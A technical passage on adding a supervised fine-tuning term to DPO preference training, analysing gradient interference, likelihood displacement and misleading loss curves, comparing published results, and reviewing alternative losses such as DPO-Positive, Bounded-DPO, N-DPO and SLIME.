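Plain displacement with α above zero means that the SFT term is too weak to stop the chosen log-probability from falling. The weight may not need to be raised, because a modest fall is often harmless. The model's responses are a better guide than the log-probability to whether the lost probability has gone to worse text.

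When the SFT term dominates, training can look successful to a developer who watches only the chosen response. Its log-probability rises, and so does the share of its tokens that the model ranks first, which Hugging Face logs as mean token accuracy. Meanwhile, reward accuracy levels off early or falls. Measuring the two losses' gradients shows whether the cause is their directions or their relative size. If the cosine between the gradients is clearly negative and the SFT term cancels most of DPO's progress, the losses conflict. If the cosine is near zero but the SFT gradient is many times larger than the DPO gradient, the SFT term is mainly using up the step size that Adam or clipping allows.

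A growing reward margin does not rule out SFT dominance. The margin can rise under SFT alone, as the average gap did in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. It also rises during displacement, although Hugging Face used to tell users that a rising margin indicates that the model is improving. Only the control runs can show how much of the growth comes from the contrast.

The average margin can also hide negative margins on some pairs. If 70% of pairs have a margin of +3 and 30% have a margin of −1, the average is +1.8, which looks healthy even though the SFT term may have reversed the contrast on the 30%. Plotting the lowest tenth of margins, or the share of pairs below zero, reveals the problem. Comparing with the α = 0 run then shows whether the SFT term made those margins negative or they would have been negative anyway, for instance because of mislabelled data.

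The least reliable curve is the total loss. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and start with a log-probability of −71, with β = 0.1 and a summed SFT weight of 1. After some training, the chosen response has risen to −60 and the rejected one to −50:

| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Preference margin | 0 | −1 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| SFT loss (summed) | 71 | 60 |
| Total loss | 71.7 | 61.3 |

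The total loss has fallen by 10, but the DPO loss has almost doubled because the policy now strongly favours the rejected response. If the SFT loss had been averaged, the total would have risen from 1.05 to 1.61, making the problem visible.

Averaging the SFT loss hides displacement instead. If the same chosen and rejected responses lose 5 and 20 in log-probability, respectively, as in the earlier example of displacement, the DPO loss drops to 0.20 while the averaged SFT loss rises only from 0.36 to 0.38. The total falls from 1.05 to 0.58, and the rise in the SFT loss is too small to notice.

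The same problem affects when to stop training. Together AI can automatically end a run once the validation loss stops improving, and many developers keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. If that loss includes a summed SFT term, the stopping point depends almost entirely on how well the model imitates the chosen responses. Selecting the checkpoint by DPO loss alone would avoid this, and requiring a minimum log-probability for the chosen responses would guard against displacement.

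## What have experiments found?

A direct test for interference compares preference margins and reward accuracy with and without the SFT term, but few published studies run one. Most compare benchmark scores, which depend on many things besides the margin. None of the papers discussed here reports a controlled run in which adding the SFT term made both the margin and reward accuracy collapse. The effects of adding it to plain DPO range from a gain of 11 percentage points on school maths problems to a loss of about 1 point on factual questions.

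### The sign of the SFT effect during a run

One team did measure the quantity that decides whether an SFT step narrows the gap. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with plain DPO. As training went on, they tracked

$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

on a set of probe examples. The value started positive and later turned negative. The log-probability of the chosen responses followed it, rising slowly at first and then falling, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout.

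Jian and colleagues wanted to explain likelihood displacement, but the same quantity also gives the effect of an SFT step on the gap between chosen and rejected responses. In this run, an SFT step would have widened the gap early on but narrowed it later. This is a problem because a fixed SFT weight is relatively strongest late in a run, when the margin is large. A developer who measured the gradients only at the first step would not have seen the conflict.

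This result comes from one small model trained without an SFT term, which would have made the gradients change differently during training. It is still the best evidence so far that the condition for reversal arises during ordinary DPO on full responses, and not only in one-token experiments.

### Small gains and small losses

Yuan and colleagues, who studied mismatch between the policy and the reference model, tested the SFT term as a baseline for their new method. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on chat data and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with SFT weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A weight of 0.03 did best on AlpacaEval 2.0, and they report scores only for that weight.

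| | Plain DPO | DPO with SFT weight 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 24.3% | 26.1% |
| Raw win rate | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Ranking accuracy | 55.9% | 56.3% |

At this weight, the term caused no visible harm but helped little. The win rate rose by 1.8 points, but AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a win rate near 24% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The gain is also the best of five attempts, selected using the same benchmark on which it was reported. Ranking accuracy barely changed, although there was room for improvement, since the team's own method, which changes how DPO uses the reference, reached 60.4%.

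Yuan and colleagues capped the weight at 0.5 because the weighted SFT loss then roughly matched the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the unweighted SFT loss must have been about 1.4, which is plausible as an average over tokens but far too small for a sum. Averaging divides the weight by the response length, so for a 200-token response, the best weight, 0.03, adds 0.00015 to the coefficient of the chosen response's gradient. DPO's coefficient starts at 0.005 or 0.05, depending on which of their two β values was used, so the SFT term had at most 3% of DPO's initial strength. The other four weights did worse, but without their scores we can't tell whether the larger ones caused interference or made no difference.

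The clearest case of no benefit comes from *Self-Memory Alignment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of factual errors. Baichuan1-Chat, a Chinese chat model, answered factual questions drawn from an online encyclopedia eight times each, and a grader compared the answers with a standard one. Correct answers became chosen responses and incorrect ones rejected responses, which gave 743,333 pairs from 98,805 questions. The last column of the table shows the change from the original model, averaged over six benchmarks.

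| Training | Factual test questions correct | AlpacaEval win rate against the original model | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 50.0% | 0 |
| SFT on one correct answer per question | 51.3% | 37.6% | +1.3 |
| DPO | 58.3% | 64.0% | +5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 54.7% | 54.5% | +4.0 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 57.2% | 63.9% | +4.1 |

The combined loss scored 1.1 points below plain DPO on facts and matched it on AlpacaEval. With 3,462 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the 1.1-point difference could be due to chance. Running SFT as a separate stage first lowered scores more, by 3.6 points on facts and 9.5 on AlpacaEval.

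These scores are also evidence against SFT dominance, since training with the combined loss gave scores close to those of DPO, not those of SFT alone. The SFT term was probably weak, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a tenth of the DPO loss's learning rate, equivalent to an SFT weight of about 0.1, with β = 0.1. They attribute the lack of benefit to the model having written both answers in each pair. They therefore expected little risk that DPO would move the model towards unfamiliar text, which the SFT term is meant to prevent.

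Cho and colleagues used a larger weight, α = 1 with β = 0.1, and also found only small differences. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on UltraFeedback and tested how well they followed instructions using IFEval. For maths, they trained the smaller model on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning pairs, and tested it on GSM8K.

| Model and test | Plain DPO | DPO with the SFT term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IFEval | 25.3 | 26.0 |
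| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 27.5 | 26.9 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and none of these differences is good evidence of a real effect. The maths result differs from that of Pang and colleagues, who gained 11 points on GSM8K with the same nominal weight and β. Pang and colleagues limited their claim to pairs generated by the model itself, whereas the term did not help Cho and colleagues, who used pairs from elsewhere.

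### When SFT and DPO take turns

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report the most striking conflict between the two losses. They tried training with both at once and then in alternation.

In the joint version, they minimised the SFT loss plus λ times the DPO loss on UltraFeedback, so a larger λ made the SFT term relatively weaker. They adjusted λ during training by comparing reward accuracy with a target. Every setting they tried gave poor benchmark results, but they published no scores for these runs.

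Wang and colleagues' rule for adjusting λ may be part of the reason. As printed, it halves λ when accuracy minus the target is below a threshold and doubles λ otherwise. This reduces the weight on DPO when accuracy is too low and increases it when accuracy is already high, so training would move further and further towards one loss or the other. The rule makes more sense if they meant the distance from the target. The appendix doesn't make clear which they meant, so the joint runs are weak evidence about a fixed SFT weight.

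The alternating version split the SFT data and the DPO data into four parts each and switched between the two. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after each stage.

| Round | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Each SFT stage took the model back to about 5%, however far DPO had raised it. In the first three rounds, DPO then reversed the drop and took the model higher than before. In the fourth, it reversed none of the drop, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. They conclude that the two objectives conflict in their setting. Drawing on Ren and Sutherland's work, they explain the conflict by saying that a stronger SFT loss restores probability to responses that DPO suppresses.

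A simpler explanation is that later training overwrote earlier training. The SFT stages appear to have used a separate set of demonstrations, not the chosen responses from the pairs, so the model was learning to imitate different data. The SFT steps were probably also much larger. Wang and colleagues usually use learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, a factor of 40. If they kept those rates here, the larger steps in each SFT stage could undo a DPO stage. In the same paper, using a smaller learning rate for the SFT stage before DPO raised win rates by up to 6 points, which fits this explanation.

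The alternating runs show that SFT can erase what DPO taught, which matters to anyone planning another SFT stage after DPO. They are weaker evidence about the combined loss, where the DPO term can respond to the SFT term's effects at every step. Wang and colleagues allow that results may be better in domains where the demonstrations are close to optimal.

### Drift from the reference without a collapsing margin

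Cho and colleagues object to the SFT term for a different reason. They argue that a weight large enough to correct DPO also pushes the policy far from the reference model.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs, for 100 epochs, with a learning rate at least 50 times that of the main experiments. With the SFT term at α = 1, the probability of the chosen responses moved towards 100% and that of the rejected responses towards 0%, so the margin between them grew.

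The SFT term did not cause most of the policy's drift from the reference model. Cho and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the reference of 347 with the SFT term and slightly more, 372, with plain DPO. The divergence was 240 with DPO-Positive and 177 with the team's own method, both of which limit how far the policy can move.

This run also cannot rule out interference in normal training. After 100 passes over 640 pairs, a model can memorise the chosen responses. Once a chosen response has nearly all the probability for its prompt, the rejected one must be improbable, whatever its gradient was earlier. SFT alone would probably have had the same result, whereas in the shorter SFT-only runs by Tajwar and colleagues the gap stayed near zero.

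The same paper also reports a result in favour of the supervised term. In a small neural network with four prompts and four responses each, plain DPO left too much probability on some responses that were absent from the data. People add the supervised term to prevent this, and in this experiment the combined loss did.

### A large margin and a lost ability

The most carefully documented run with an SFT term also gives that term the largest relative weight. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using eight random seeds and fixing the analysis plan before running six of them. Both losses were averaged over tokens, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.5.

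The pairs were of two kinds:

- In 378 pairs, the chosen response was a detailed analysis of about 200 words. The rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers, dates and section references.
- In 171 pairs, both responses were short commands to a software tool, with identical arguments. The rejected one named the wrong tool.

Both losses use the same averaging, so their coefficients can be compared directly. The SFT coefficient was 0.5 throughout, while DPO's started at 0.25. When the margin reached 7, DPO's coefficient had fallen to about 0.0005, a thousandth of the SFT coefficient. If the SFT term had been noticeably narrowing the margin, the margin should have stopped growing long before it reached 7.

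The average margin on the training pairs reached 7.1 and was still rising when training stopped. On held-out pairs it reached 7.0. More than 96% of the margin came from rejected responses losing probability, while the chosen responses' implicit reward stayed almost flat, ending at +0.03. This is close to what developers hope the combined loss will do, which is to keep chosen responses stable and strongly suppress rejected ones.

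The resting-margin formula suggests that the SFT term interfered little. With α = β and plain gradient steps, a margin still rising near 7 means that the SFT term's narrowing effect b was below about a thousandth of DPO's widening effect a, or was negative. Yuan used AdamW, so the figure is only a rough guide. The tool commands were near-duplicates with a shared ending, a type of pair that looked risky in the gradient analysis, but their average margin still reached 4.9. They were only about seven or eight words long, though, so little shared text followed the tool name to outweigh the difference.

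The rest of the result is less encouraging. Yuan tested the models on three tasks with exact answers, 160 items each:

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the company, section and date from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Write a correct tool command | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% |

The score on the sorting task fell by 30 points. In some of its errors, the model made up category names that had the right capitalised format but were not among the five permitted. These invented names peaked at 20% of answers when the margin was about 3 and later fell to 11%, while wrong choices among the five valid categories kept increasing. The model did not start writing long analyses in place of labels, so simple imitation of the wordy chosen responses does not explain the drop.

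The log-probability of the correct answers to the test items also fell, by 0.15 nats (natural-log units) per token on extraction, 1.04 on tool commands and 1.47 on sorting. So the SFT term kept the probability of the chosen responses steady but did not protect good responses to other prompts. This matters to anyone who adds the term to preserve general abilities, because it directly supports only text like the chosen responses.

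About 9 of the 30 points were lost by step 20, when the margin was still below 1. Yuan suggests that the lack of a learning-rate warm-up may account for some of that early loss. The run shows that a large margin and a serious loss of ability can occur together in training with a strong SFT term. Yuan ran no comparison without the term, so it is unclear how it affected the margin, or whether it limited the loss of ability or caused part of it.

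Yuan trained with the base model's weights compressed to 4 bits. When the same adapters ran on the uncompressed model, the average margin was 2.9 instead of 7.1. The margin fell from 8.1 to 2.5 for the wordy pairs but only from 4.9 to 4.0 for the tool commands, so the tool commands then had the larger margin. A difference in numerical precision between two runs could therefore look like interference from the SFT term, or hide real interference.

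### What might explain the disagreement

Across the studies that compare SFT alone, DPO alone and the combined loss, the combined loss gained most where SFT did better than DPO. The table orders the results by how much better SFT did than DPO. Besides the SFT term, Jian and colleagues' combined method has a penalty on gradient lengths, separate parameters for the two losses and a higher learning rate than their DPO baseline, so their rows overstate the effect of the SFT term.

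| Study and test | SFT alone | DPO alone | Combined | Gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues, GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.3 | 35.4 | 49.3 | +13.9 |
| Pang and colleagues, MATH | 16.8 | 12.4 | 17.7 | +5.3 |
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 65.2 | 61.8 | 73.1 | +11.3 |
| Jian and colleagues, GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 50.5 | 49.6 | 54.4 | +4.8 |
| Cho and colleagues, IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.0 | 25.3 | 26.0 | +0.7 |
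| Pang and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 | +2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, factual questions | 51.3 | 58.3 | 57.2 | −1.1 |

In the four rows where SFT beat DPO, the combined loss improved on DPO by between 4.8 and 13.9 points. In the other three, the difference was between −1.1 and 2.0. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because SFT's lead and the combined loss's gain are both measured against the same DPO score, so an unlucky DPO run makes both look larger. The starting points also differ. Cho and colleagues and Jian and colleagues ran DPO from the SFT model, while Pang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues started both SFT and DPO from the same chat model. The pattern is still plausible, because when a model has much to learn by copying good responses, an SFT term adds something that DPO's contrast between chosen and rejected responses lacks.

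The difference in task may explain why two studies disagree about the SFT term. Pang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both had the model write its own chosen and rejected responses, but the term helped a lot in the study that used worked solutions and not at all in the one that used factual questions. A correct worked solution contains steps that the model can reuse on other problems, while a correct date is of little use for the next question. This is conjecture, since nobody has varied the task while holding the rest fixed.

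The source of the chosen responses probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on answers from three sources, using either SFT on correct answers or DPO on pairs from the same source. The table shows the average change over the six benchmarks.

| Who wrote the answers | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | −0.7 | +2.2 |
| Baichuan | −13.6 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4 | −23.2 | −0.7 |

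SFT on GPT-4's answers badly damaged general performance, while DPO on pairs from the same sources did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to the difference between GPT-4's short, plain style and the trained model's own. A style shared by the chosen and rejected responses mostly cancels in DPO, but SFT has no such cancellation. Adding an SFT term to DPO should therefore carry some of the same risk, in proportion to the term's weight, when the chosen responses were not written by the model being trained.

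However, when Zhang and colleagues paired GPT-4's correct answers with Baichuan1-Chat's own incorrect ones, only 5% of the model's factual answers were correct after plain DPO. These chosen and rejected responses differed in style as well as accuracy, and DPO could reduce its loss by exploiting the style. An SFT term might have kept the model closer to the correct answers, but Zhang and colleagues tested the combined loss only on pairs the model had written itself. Its effect on the pairs with GPT-4's answers, where it could have helped or harmed most, remains untested.

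Differences in weight explain less of the disagreement than you might expect. The next table compares the SFT and DPO coefficients at the start of training for a 200-token chosen response.

| Study | SFT weight | β | SFT coefficient relative to DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues (Llama-3-8B) | 0.03 | 0.01 or 0.1 | 0.03 or 0.003 |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 if averaged, 2 if summed |
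| Cho and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 if averaged, 20 if summed |
| Yuan (Qwen3.5-4B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

If Cho and colleagues' code averaged the SFT loss, they gave it the same relative weight as Pang and colleagues did, so the weight can't explain why their GSM8K results were so different. The remaining possible explanations are the preference pairs, the model and chance.

The weights help explain why none of these papers describes a collapse. Most of these runs probably had an SFT term much weaker than DPO at the start, and the calculations with fixed gradients predict little interference at that strength. The one run whose SFT coefficient was certainly larger than DPO's used pairs that were easy to tell apart. Selection may also contribute, because developers try several weights and publish the best, so runs that the SFT term seriously harmed are less likely to be published.

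There is also some reason to distrust small differences between methods in general. Yuan cites a controlled comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after Li corrected for the number of comparisons.

A collapse seems most likely when long pairs differ in only a few words and the SFT loss is summed over tokens, with α = 1 and β = 0.1. None of these studies covers that setting.

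## How can a model be kept fluent without losing the contrast?

An SFT term pushes up the probability of the chosen response with constant strength, regardless of what happens to the rejected one. Most developers only need chosen responses to keep their probability, or the model to keep writing well, and both are possible without constantly pushing up the responses that DPO compares.

### SFT first, then the contrast

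The simplest option is to finish SFT before DPO begins, so that the SFT loss can't oppose the contrast and only the DPO loss acts on the rejected response.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared this with training on both losses at once. They used ORPO, the method by Hong and colleagues that merges SFT and preference training into one stage:

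$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the length-normalised probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so each is a typical probability per token. The first part of the loss is an SFT term, and the second compares the odds of the two responses without needing a reference model. They also tested ASFT, which raises the chosen odds and lowers the rejected odds separately.

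The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback.

| Starting model | Loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Contrast and SFT term | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT model | Contrast and SFT term | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| SFT model | Contrast alone | 24.1% | 16.4% |

The SFT model scored 6.7%, and DPO from the same starting point scored 23.4%. The last two rows differ only in the SFT term and the learning rate, which the team tuned separately for each. Dropping the SFT term from ORPO raised its score by 10.7 points, with standard errors below 1.

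The SFT term was probably strong in these runs. At the start, ORPO's contrast has a coefficient of about $0.5\lambda/(1-p_w)$ on the chosen response. With λ = 1 and a typical token probability of 0.5, this equals the SFT term's coefficient of 1. In most of the DPO recipes with known weights, the SFT term started at a tenth of DPO's strength or less. Gorbatovski and colleagues also point out that the contrasts in ORPO and ASFT already contain $-\log p_w$, so the extra term may be redundant. They report no margins for these runs, so it is unclear whether the SFT term reversed the contrast on some pairs or only left less of each update for it.

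Multiplying the log-odds by a tuned constant β, as DPO does with its log-ratios, added 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT, on top of the gain from a separate SFT stage. The SFT stage can be short. When it used about a tenth of the UltraChat dataset, some 21,000 conversations, every method reached at least 95% of the score it got with the full dataset.

When SFT comes before DPO, nothing keeps the chosen response's probability from falling once DPO starts, and a longer SFT stage can make the squeezing effect worse. Ren and Sutherland weaken that effect by running SFT on both responses before DPO. But this also trains the model to write responses that raters rejected, which DPO then has to undo. That is a poor choice if the rejected responses are unsafe and not merely weaker.

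### A penalty that acts only when needed

DPO-Positive, the 2024 method by Pal and colleagues, leaves DPO alone until the chosen response falls below its reference probability. With $r_w$ for the chosen response's implicit reward, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \lambda \max(0, -r_w)\big)$$

If $r_w$ is positive, this is plain DPO. If it is negative, a training step moves the parameters along

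$$\beta\sigma(\cdot)\,\big[(1+\lambda)\, g_w - g_l\big]$$

where the dot stands for the penalised margin with its sign reversed. The penalty is therefore an SFT term with weight $\lambda\beta\sigma(\cdot)$ that switches itself off.

In the earlier two-gradient example, a DPO step lowers the chosen response by 0.2 and widens the gap by 0.85. While the penalty is active, the chosen response rises if λ is above 0.2, and the gap narrows if λ is above 4.25. But a large λ does little harm, because the chosen response soon climbs back to the reference and the penalty stops. The chosen response then hovers there, with the penalty active on a fraction 0.2/λ of the steps. During this phase the gap widens by 0.81 per step on average, whatever the value of λ, which is only 0.04 less than without the penalty.

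This loss still doesn't limit how far the rejected response's probability can fall. This is the main objection of Cho and colleagues, who show that a policy can minimise the loss by driving that probability to zero, without raising the chosen response's probability above its level under the reference model. In their small network with four responses per prompt, DPO-Positive stopped the chosen response's probability from falling, but on one prompt it barely rose. Some responses absent from the data kept too much probability, as they did under plain DPO.

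A related idea is to keep the SFT term on all the time but let its weight shrink along with DPO's. Setting $\alpha = \kappa\beta\sigma(-m)$ for some constant κ gives the update

$$\beta\sigma(-m)\,\big[(1+\kappa)\, g_w - g_l\big]$$

The balance between the losses no longer depends on the margin. In the example, any κ between 0.2 and 4.25 protects the chosen response and lets the gap grow throughout training, whereas the safe range for a fixed weight shrinks as the margin grows. There is also no resting margin, because the gradients of both losses shrink together.

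This proposal is supported by algebra, not by a training run. The code would have to treat the weight as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise the optimiser can shrink the SFT part of the loss just by inflating the margin. The protection also weakens on pairs with large margins, where updates from other pairs can still lower the probability of the chosen response.

### A limit on what the rejected response can contribute

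Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, changes the contrast so that pushing down the rejected response soon stops paying. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big), \qquad \pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

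The mixture's probability for the rejected response can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)$. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, reducing the policy's probability of the rejected response to zero adds only 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07 to the quantity inside the sigmoid. Any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely. For a single pair, the loss reaches its minimum only when the chosen response has probability one.

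The same limit gives a floor for the chosen response. Suppose the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value. Then the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_w|x)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l|x)$ never falls below $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)$. Combining this with the lower limit on the mixture gives

$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

With λ = 0.5, the log-probability of the whole chosen response can drop by at most 0.69, which is tiny for a 200-token response. But training reduces the average loss over many pairs, so the loss on a particular pair can rise, and in a real run the log-probability of its chosen response can drop by more than 0.69.

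The gradient shows the price. Bounded-DPO moves the parameters along $g_w - f g_l$, times the usual β and sigmoid factor, where f is the policy's share of the mixture:

$$f = \frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l|x)}$$

At λ = 0.5, f starts at 0.5, then drops to 0.12 once the rejected log-probability has fallen by 2 and to 0.007 once it has fallen by 5. For a 200-token response, a fall of 5 is only 0.025 per token. After that, the method is practically SFT on the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as the loss falls.

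If the two gradients are similar, the rejected response may not fall at all. In the two-gradient example, the first step raises the chosen response by 0.4 and the rejected one by 0.075. Because f grows whenever the rejected response rises, that response settles slightly above its reference probability, while the chosen one keeps gaining. The contrast survives, but it comes from raising the chosen response rather than lowering the rejected one.

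Cho and colleagues included both methods in the comparison that tested the SFT term.

| Model and test | DPO | DPO-Positive | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IFEval | 25.3 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.7 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 27.5 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

No single gain is much larger than the sampling error, but they are all in the same direction, and Bounded-DPO beat DPO at every value of λ tested on the smaller model.

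### Keeping the pair's total probability constant

N-DPO targets the probability that leaks to text outside the pair when both responses fall. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, penalise any change in the pair's total:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{N-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\big(\log S_\theta - \log S_{\text{ref}}\big)^2$$

$S_\theta$ is the sum of the two responses' length-normalised probabilities under the policy, and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the same sum under the reference. The DPO loss here also uses length-normalised probabilities. If both responses start at 0.5 per token, moving to 0.6 and 0.4 incurs no penalty, but moving to 0.45 and 0.35 does, as does moving to 0.6 and 0.55. The penalty therefore discourages displacement, where both probabilities fall, and the pattern typical of a dominant SFT term, where both rise.

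Im and colleagues trained three chat models on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, for two of the models, reward accuracy on held-out pairs, computed with length-normalised rewards.

| Training | Mistral-7B win rate | Llama-3.1-8B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate | Llama reward accuracy | OLMo reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% | – | – |
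| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% | 77.2% | 73.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| DPO with the SFT term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% | 37.7% | 59.1% |

The last row shows a collapse that did not appear in the earlier comparisons. Llama's reward accuracy was 37.7%, which means that training moved the model towards the rejected response on most held-out pairs. Mistral's accuracy also fell, from 80.7% with DPO to 53.2% with the SFT term.

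The Llama result needs some caution, because two tables in the paper give different scores for DPO with the SFT term on the older AlpacaEval 1 (76.4% and 93.5%). The two tables nearly agree for the other two models. Im and colleagues do not list the SFT weight among their hyperparameters, so it is hard to say how strong the term was when it did the damage. The damage was also limited to some tests, since Mistral gained an average of 3.9 points with the SFT term on seven tests of knowledge and common sense, more than with any other method.

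DPO-Positive kept those test scores slightly above the starting model's in all three cases, but its win rates stayed near or below the starting point. It seems to have preserved the models' existing abilities without improving them much.

Part of N-DPO's lead comes from length normalisation. In a separate ablation, the penalty itself added 0.7 to 1.9 points over length-normalised DPO. The penalty also reduces the contrast somewhat. Raising λ from 0.025 to 0.1 cut the average margin by 8% to 11%, although reward accuracy changed by at most a little over one point.

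The team also found that a few tokens account for much of the fall in the chosen response's probability under DPO. Most tokens in Llama's responses changed in log-probability by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10. This concentration may explain why DPO models often write well despite large displacement. The N-DPO penalty acts mostly on the tokens that fall most, because improbable tokens have the largest gradients.

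Cal-DPO, another 2024 method, adds two squared penalties to the contrast, which pull each response's log-ratio to the reference towards an absolute target. The target is +1/(2β) for the chosen response and −1/(2β) for the rejected one, or +5 and −5 at β = 0.1. This stops the chosen response's probability from sinking and the rejected one's from falling indefinitely.

In Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, Cal-DPO matched DPO on summarisation but scored 15.2% against DPO's 19.0% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests for which another model judges the responses. Both scores are for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the four methods that score responses separately did worse on Arena-Hard than each of the four that compare the responses in a pair. The researchers suggest that the separate scores keep changing on pairs the model already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity. An SFT term also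 acts on one response at a time, so the same argument may apply to it.

### A floor under the rejected tokens

Rejected responses contain plenty of ordinary words and correct grammar, and pushing them down too far can damage both. SLIME, by Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, sets a floor under each of their tokens. The loss has three parts and no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_w\,\bar\ell_w \;+\; \lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in y_l}\Big[\text{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(t) - \delta\big)^{p}\Big] \;+\; \lambda_d\,\max(0,\, m_h-\Delta)\;\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big)$$

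$\bar\ell_w$ is the chosen response's average log-probability per token, and Δ is that average minus the rejected response's. The first part is an SFT term, and the second is the floor. The floor uses softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of max(0, z), so the penalty is negligible for probable tokens and steep for improbable ones. With the default δ = 1.25 and p = 2.5, the penalty before weighting is 0.04 for a token with 90% probability and 21 for a token with 1% probability. The third part supplies the contrast and becomes zero once Δ reaches the hard margin, $m_h$ = 1.5.

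SLIME keeps the supervised (SFT) term but gives it a weight of only 0.1, while the contrast has a coefficient of about 1.2 when the gap between the two responses is zero. The contrast switches off once the gap reaches 1.5. If the SFT term then narrows the gap, the contrast switches back on at about twice the SFT term's strength.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers out of 10, SLIME beat DPO by 0.6 to 1.0 points on each. On Arena-Hard, SLIME was ahead on two models and behind on one, by margins of about 1 point. On Gemma3-4B, removing only the SFT term from SLIME's loss lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. Removing only the floor lowered it to 5.74.

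The supervised term clearly helped in this design. But SLIME has no reference model to limit how far the policy drifts, so it relies on the term more than DPO would. SLIME also has at least seven settings to tune. Changing just the exponent p lowered the MT-Bench score to between 5.66 and 5.86, so part of the reported gain may come from choosing the best value on the test itself, whereas DPO was run at only one value of β.

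### Anchoring the model on other text

All these methods protect fluency through the preference pairs. If another model wrote the chosen responses, they can be the wrong text to protect.

Models differ in how they write answers, such as how they lay out a calculation or when they check a step. SFT on another model's responses raises the probability of that model's style at every token, including the parts of the style that have nothing to do with quality. The policy then has to answer new questions in a style it has had little training on, and mistakes build up over a long answer. This can hurt performance even when the other model is stronger. It would explain why Zhang and colleagues' model lost 23 points after SFT on GPT-4's answers, and perhaps why the SFT term did so much damage in Im and colleagues' runs, where the chosen responses came from other models.

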